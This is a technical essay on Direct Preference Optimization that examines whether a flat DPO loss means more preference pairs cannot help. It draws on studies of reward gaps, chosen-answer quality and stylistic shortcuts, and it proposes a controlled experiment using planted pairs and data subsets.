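The idea that a plateau shows more data cannot help is a way of reading logs, not a published argument, and people who post about plateaus on forums don't necessarily share it. The user who asked *Why is my DPO validation loss not decreasing?* had tried many strategies without improvement and wanted to know the cause. In *Plateau in Eval Loss after 100 steps in DPO Training*, another user had added broader and better data and changed β and the learning rate, but the evaluation loss and reward metrics still flattened after exactly 100 steps every time.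 That user suspected a hidden factor in the training dynamics, not useless data.

### From one flat run to a judgement about the pairs

If β is tiny or the reference model changes during training, the loss can stay at ln 2 even when the model has learned something. The developer therefore first needs to compare the trained model with the starting model, for example by measuring the KL divergence between them.

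Even if the policy really didn't change, the run tested the pairs with only one learning rate, one β, one starting model and one implementation. A bug in the code, a long warm-up or a β in Kruzhilov's dead zone can keep good pairs from having any visible effect.

How far the loss falls can depend heavily on the starting model. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which reads both images and text, on preference pairs that other researchers had gathered for a different family of models. With plain DPO at β = 0.001, the loss fell slowly. When they trained the model to imitate the chosen answers before running DPO, the final loss was lower and the reward accuracy higher. They attribute the slow start to a mismatch between the model's own answers and the dataset's. The small β probably contributed. In either case, the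 pairs contained a preference that the model could learn.

β can also decide whether training on given pairs has the desired effect. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) describes a sweep over β with Mistral 7B, in which every run started from the same checkpoint. The margin on a set of logic probes was negative at low and high β. It turned positive only at a few values near 0.01, such as 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. A developer who had tried a single β outside that band would have thought that DPO could not produce this result. A few isolated positive points can also be partly noise, so such a sweep needs repeated runs.

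Some pairs lack a usable signal, such as those with random labels or those from self-play that has reached its goal. Even then, more pairs will fail to help only if they resemble the old ones. A larger sample can also reveal a preference too weak to show up in a small one.

*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) reports a case in which new problems helped. Repeated rounds of DPO tend to stop improving a model, and the paper suggests two reasons. The automatically written test cases used to judge answers may stop getting better. As the model improves, more problems also become too easy, while on the hardest ones it never produces a correct answer to use as the chosen one. The researchers therefore split a collection of maths problems into five equal parts and used a new part in each round. The model improved consistently over the five rounds.

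### Wide and narrow reward gaps from the same answers

The clearest evidence against the last step comes from an experiment that held the prompts, the model and the reward model constant. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train, and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, then picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They made one dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one. They trained four models on each dataset, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B after supervised training and the released Instruct version of each.

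Xiao and colleagues compared the training loss of the two Instruct models on six datasets that all used the highest-scoring answer as chosen. The loss fell further when the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores was wider. It stagnated when the rejected answer scored two standard deviations above the mean (μ + 2σ). They call this underfitting and assume that the model could hardly distinguish the two answers.

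They repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct and 400 answers per prompt. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The gaps are rough estimates that assume normally distributed scores, which would put the best of 400 answers about 3σ above the mean.

| Rejected answer | Approximate gap to the chosen answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 6σ | 42.0 |
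| μ − 2σ | 5σ | 49.1 |
| μ − σ | 4σ | 48.3 |
| μ | 3σ | 48.2 |
| μ + σ | 2σ | 42.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 1σ | 28.4 |
| No DPO | – | 23.8 |

(One table in the paper gives 16.58 for the model without DPO, but the same number appears elsewhere as another model's result, so it is probably a copying error.)

Training on the pairs in the sixth row left the loss flat, but training on other pairs from the same pool of answers doubled the model's win rate. A developer who had only the sixth-row pairs and followed the reasoning at the start of this section would have wrongly concluded that preference data could not improve the model further.

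Training on even the pairs with the narrowest gap seems to have improved the model. Its win rate was 4.7 points higher than without DPO, about twice the sampling error for a benchmark of 805 questions. Because β was only 0.01, the loss could look flat even though the policy had changed.

The width of the gap doesn't fully explain the win rate. Pairs of answers at μ + 2σ and μ + σ are also about 1σ apart, but they gave a win rate of 35.2%, nearly seven points more than the narrowest pairs in the table. One possible reason is that the very highest scores partly reflect reward model errors, so the label is less reliable there.

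### New pairs with better answers

New pairs can also help because they contain answers that the old ones lacked. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that if a very good answer never appears in the dataset, either as chosen or as rejected, a DPO update leaves its probability unchanged.

DPO can change the probability of an answer that is missing from the data, although it has no direct way of making that answer more likely. Suppose a prompt has three possible one-token answers, each with a probability of one third, and the only preference pair contains the first two. DPO raises the logit of the chosen token, lowers that of the rejected one and leaves the third alone. If the two changes are +1 and −1, the third answer's probability still drops from 0.33 to 0.24, because the probabilities must add up to one. In a real network, the answers also share weights, so training on one answer can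 make a similar one more likely.

The paper also derives the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions:

best policy(y) ∝ ref(y) × (chosen(y) / rejected(y))^(1/β)

Here chosen(y) and rejected(y) are the probabilities that y is drawn as the chosen and as the rejected answer. If their ratio is 1 for every answer, the best policy is the reference model, as in self-play that has reached its goal. For an answer that never appears, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the data don't determine its value. Even a perfectly executed flat run therefore shows that the ratio is close to 1 only for the answers in this dataset, and is no evidence about other answers.

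To test how much the answers matter, the researchers trained the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B on six sets of UltraFeedback pairs. They scored the answers with a reward model and varied both the quality of the chosen answers and the gap between chosen and rejected answers. The table lists the sets by the average score of their chosen answers, with length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates averaged over three runs.

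| Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |
| No DPO | – | 12.7 |

The win rates follow the quality of the chosen answers exactly. With the same chosen answers, a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. With similar gaps, better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Training on any of the three small-gap sets, including the one with the worst answers, still gave much better results than no DPO.

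This result and those of Xiao and colleagues both fit the view that the two answers have to differ enough, and that beyond this point a worse rejected answer adds little. Xiao and colleagues found that the choice of rejected answer moved the win rate from 28% to 49%, but most of that change came from the two narrowest gaps. Between 3σ and 5σ, the win rate changed by less than a point.

Part of the benefit of better answers doesn't depend on preferences. In another experiment, the researchers compared supervised training on the best answers with DPO that used the same answers as chosen and the model's own current answers as rejected. On UltraFeedback, supervised training had a win rate of 35.8% and DPO had 37.6%. A developer whose preference loss is flat may therefore still gain a lot by training the model to imitate the chosen answers.

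The paper goes too far when it treats the quality of the chosen answers as a limit on how good the model can get. The delta learning hypothesis holds that a consistent difference in quality can be enough to improve the model, even if the chosen answers are worse than the model's own. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) report that DPO raised a model's score on GSM, a set of school maths problems, from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the training data scored only 46.4%. New pairs can therefore be useful even if they contain no better answers.

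### When the loss falls and the model does not improve

A falling loss does not prove that preference data is useful, which is a reason to doubt that a flat loss proves it is useless. Xiao and colleagues compared the training losses of six datasets. The dataset that paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one had the lowest loss, but its win rate was at least five points below the best. As they increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 20, 60 and 400, training on these extreme pairs reached a lower loss, while the win rate went from 45.2% to 46.9%, 43.0% and 42.0%.

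The paper attributes the decline to overfitting to outliers and supports this with a calculation that puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss. But DPO's loss depends on the policy's implicit rewards, not on a reward model's scores, so the calculation doesn't describe DPO. The decline was measured, so it holds even if this explanation is wrong.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports an even lower final loss of 0.037, compared with 0.473 for ordinary DPO. Its method trains only on pairs that pass a strict test of agreement between several evaluators. The paper warns that the low loss shows only that the model separates the selected labels, not that it generalises.

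A model may also lower the loss by learning the wrong difference between the answers. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied answer pairs in which one larger model writes every chosen answer and one smaller model writes every rejected answer, so no judge has to compare them. They took the prompts from an existing preference dataset, where a judge model had ranked answers from many models. Then they generated new answers with five pairs of larger and smaller models and trained on them for 1,000 steps.

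Averaged over models, pairs and learning rates, reward accuracy was about 27% higher on the single-pair data than on the original data, and the margins were larger too. But benchmark scores were lower with the single-pair data. The table gives the average change in these scores after DPO, in percentage points, across four benchmarks in the first row and seven in the others.

| Trained model | Original data | Single pairs, average | Nine generators |
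|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Curci and colleagues explain the gap with habits of style. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share p of its answers and the smaller model in a share q. Someone who looks only at this feature, and guesses when the two answers don't differ in it, picks the chosen answer with probability

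½ + ½ |p − q|

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, this is 80%. A policy that had learned only to prefer bold text could lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.358. More pairs from the same two models would not help, because the difference in how often they use bold text would stay the same.

To check whether such habits exist, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to maths problems using 11 formatting features, such as bullet points and bold text. It separated the answers perfectly for one pair of models. For another pair, whose answers hardly differed in length, the area under the ROC curve was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

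The experiment doesn't prove that style caused the poor results, since nobody removed the stylistic differences and trained again. High reward accuracy could also have a harmless cause, because a consistent difference in quality is easier to learn than an inconsistent judge's verdicts. The last column of the table, where the answers came from nine models but still no judge compared them, gives some support to the style explanation. The average improved for three of the four models, though it remained well below the result with the original data.

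In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) found that the margin was also a poor guide to the best checkpoint. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle simulated customer-service requests in four domains, including airlines, shops and banking. The 161 preference pairs came from points where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions. Tang compared 16 DPO configurations, three of which appear in the table.

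| Configuration | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Effect on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β 0.20, 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | average task reward rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| β 0.20, 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| β 0.15, 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

The checkpoint with the smallest margin in the table performed best. Tang recommends choosing checkpoints whose chosen reward is still positive. This worked for these configurations but isn't a general rule, since the chosen reward ended well below zero in the successful Zephyr run from the first section. Tang's pairs came from the evaluation tasks, which were also used to choose among the 16 configurations, so the gain to 0.355 may be partly luck.

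Yu and colleagues show that training on the wrong pairs can make a model worse than it was before. Using the same training recipe, they compared two ways of choosing pairs from the model's own answers to questions about images. The model's average score on three benchmarks was 81.1 before this training. It fell to 75.8 with pairs chosen by outcome alone and rose to 82.7 with pairs chosen using a detailed checklist for each question.

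### A test that could settle the question

Deciding whether to collect more data requires evidence of how the model behaves when trained on different amounts of data. Once the checks for faults described earlier are complete, a four-stage experiment could provide that evidence.

Using a single learning rate and β for all data could make good pairs look useless or harmful, so the first step is to tune both separately for each kind of data. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often did serious damage with the single-pair data, while 10⁻⁷ frequently gave the best results. They had to extend their search to lower rates to make the comparison fair.

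Next, the developer adds planted pairs as a positive control. These pairs express an obvious, artificial preference that a working setup should be able to learn. The developer can follow the example of *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026), which used DPO to train 50 separate LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular item, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. The paper then tested each adapter on 160 prompts in which the other items were new. On average, the model picked the preferred item on 88% of prompts, up from 27%, close to chance, before training.

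Their learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times TRL's default for DPO, and they trained for six epochs. A separate run with those settings would show little about the developer's own run, so the planted pairs belong in the same batches as the real ones. They should include long answers as well as single words, because one-word preferences are unusually easy to learn. Placing the planted difference near the end of some long answers also tests for truncation. The developer should log the loss on the planted pairs separately. If three pairs in every batch of 64 are planted and reach a loss of 0.1 while the others stay at ln 2, the average falls only from 0.693 to 0.665.

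The third stage is to train on 25%, 50% and 100% of the real pairs, using the same number of updates for each. Suppose there are 19,200 pairs and each batch holds 64. One pass over each subset would take 75, 150 and 300 updates, so the smallest subset might do worse because training was shorter. With 300 updates for all three, training makes four passes over the smallest subset, two over half the data and one over the full dataset. The comparison then shows whether new pairs help more than repeats of old ones.

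The subsets should be random, because selecting pairs by quality changes more than the amount of data. When Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum rating gap from 1 to 5, the average rating of the rejected answers fell from 3.70 to 0.92. They point out that the number of updates changed as well. *Less Data, Better Alignment* has the same problem. Its model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 7.05 with all 54,236 pairs to 7.50 with the best 1,871, then fell to 7.18 with only 542. Since the smaller sets contained better pairs, these scores reflect both quantity and quality.

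Finally, the developer scores the model's answers to held-out prompts. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports such a curve for its own variant of DPO, trained on different shares of about 27,000 pairs. A separate reward model rated the answers less helpful as the share got smaller. A reward model can favour the same superficial features as the training labels, so it is safer to have people or an unrelated judge compare the answers with those of the starting model.

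Testing whether more data helps requires several random seeds, each with its own random subsets. In *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (2024), the benefit of DPO dropped sharply at around 60% of the data and then recovered, and one of three runs differed noticeably from the other two. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, win rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2.4 points. With that much variation, two single runs would typically differ by about 3.4 points even if the amount of data had no effect. Averaging five seeds for each amount would reduce this chance difference to about 1.5 points.

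| Planted pairs | Behaviour on held-out prompts | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| not learned | any | the setup can't learn even an obvious preference, so the run is no test of the real pairs |
| learned | better with more data | further pairs of this kind will probably help, even if the loss is nearly flat |
| learned | equally improved with all three amounts | the pairs are useful, but more of the same will add little |
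| learned | no better with any amount | the signal is absent or too weak for this model and this amount of data |
| learned | worse, while the margins on real pairs grow | the model is learning something unwanted, such as a habit of style |

Only the third and fourth rows support a decision to stop collecting pairs, and only pairs of the same kind. To test whether another kind would help, the developer can replace half of the real pairs with pairs from a new source, such as better answers or a wider range of models, keeping the total number of pairs and updates the same. A separate run with supervised training on the new chosen answers would show how much of any gain comes from the answers themselves rather than the preferences.
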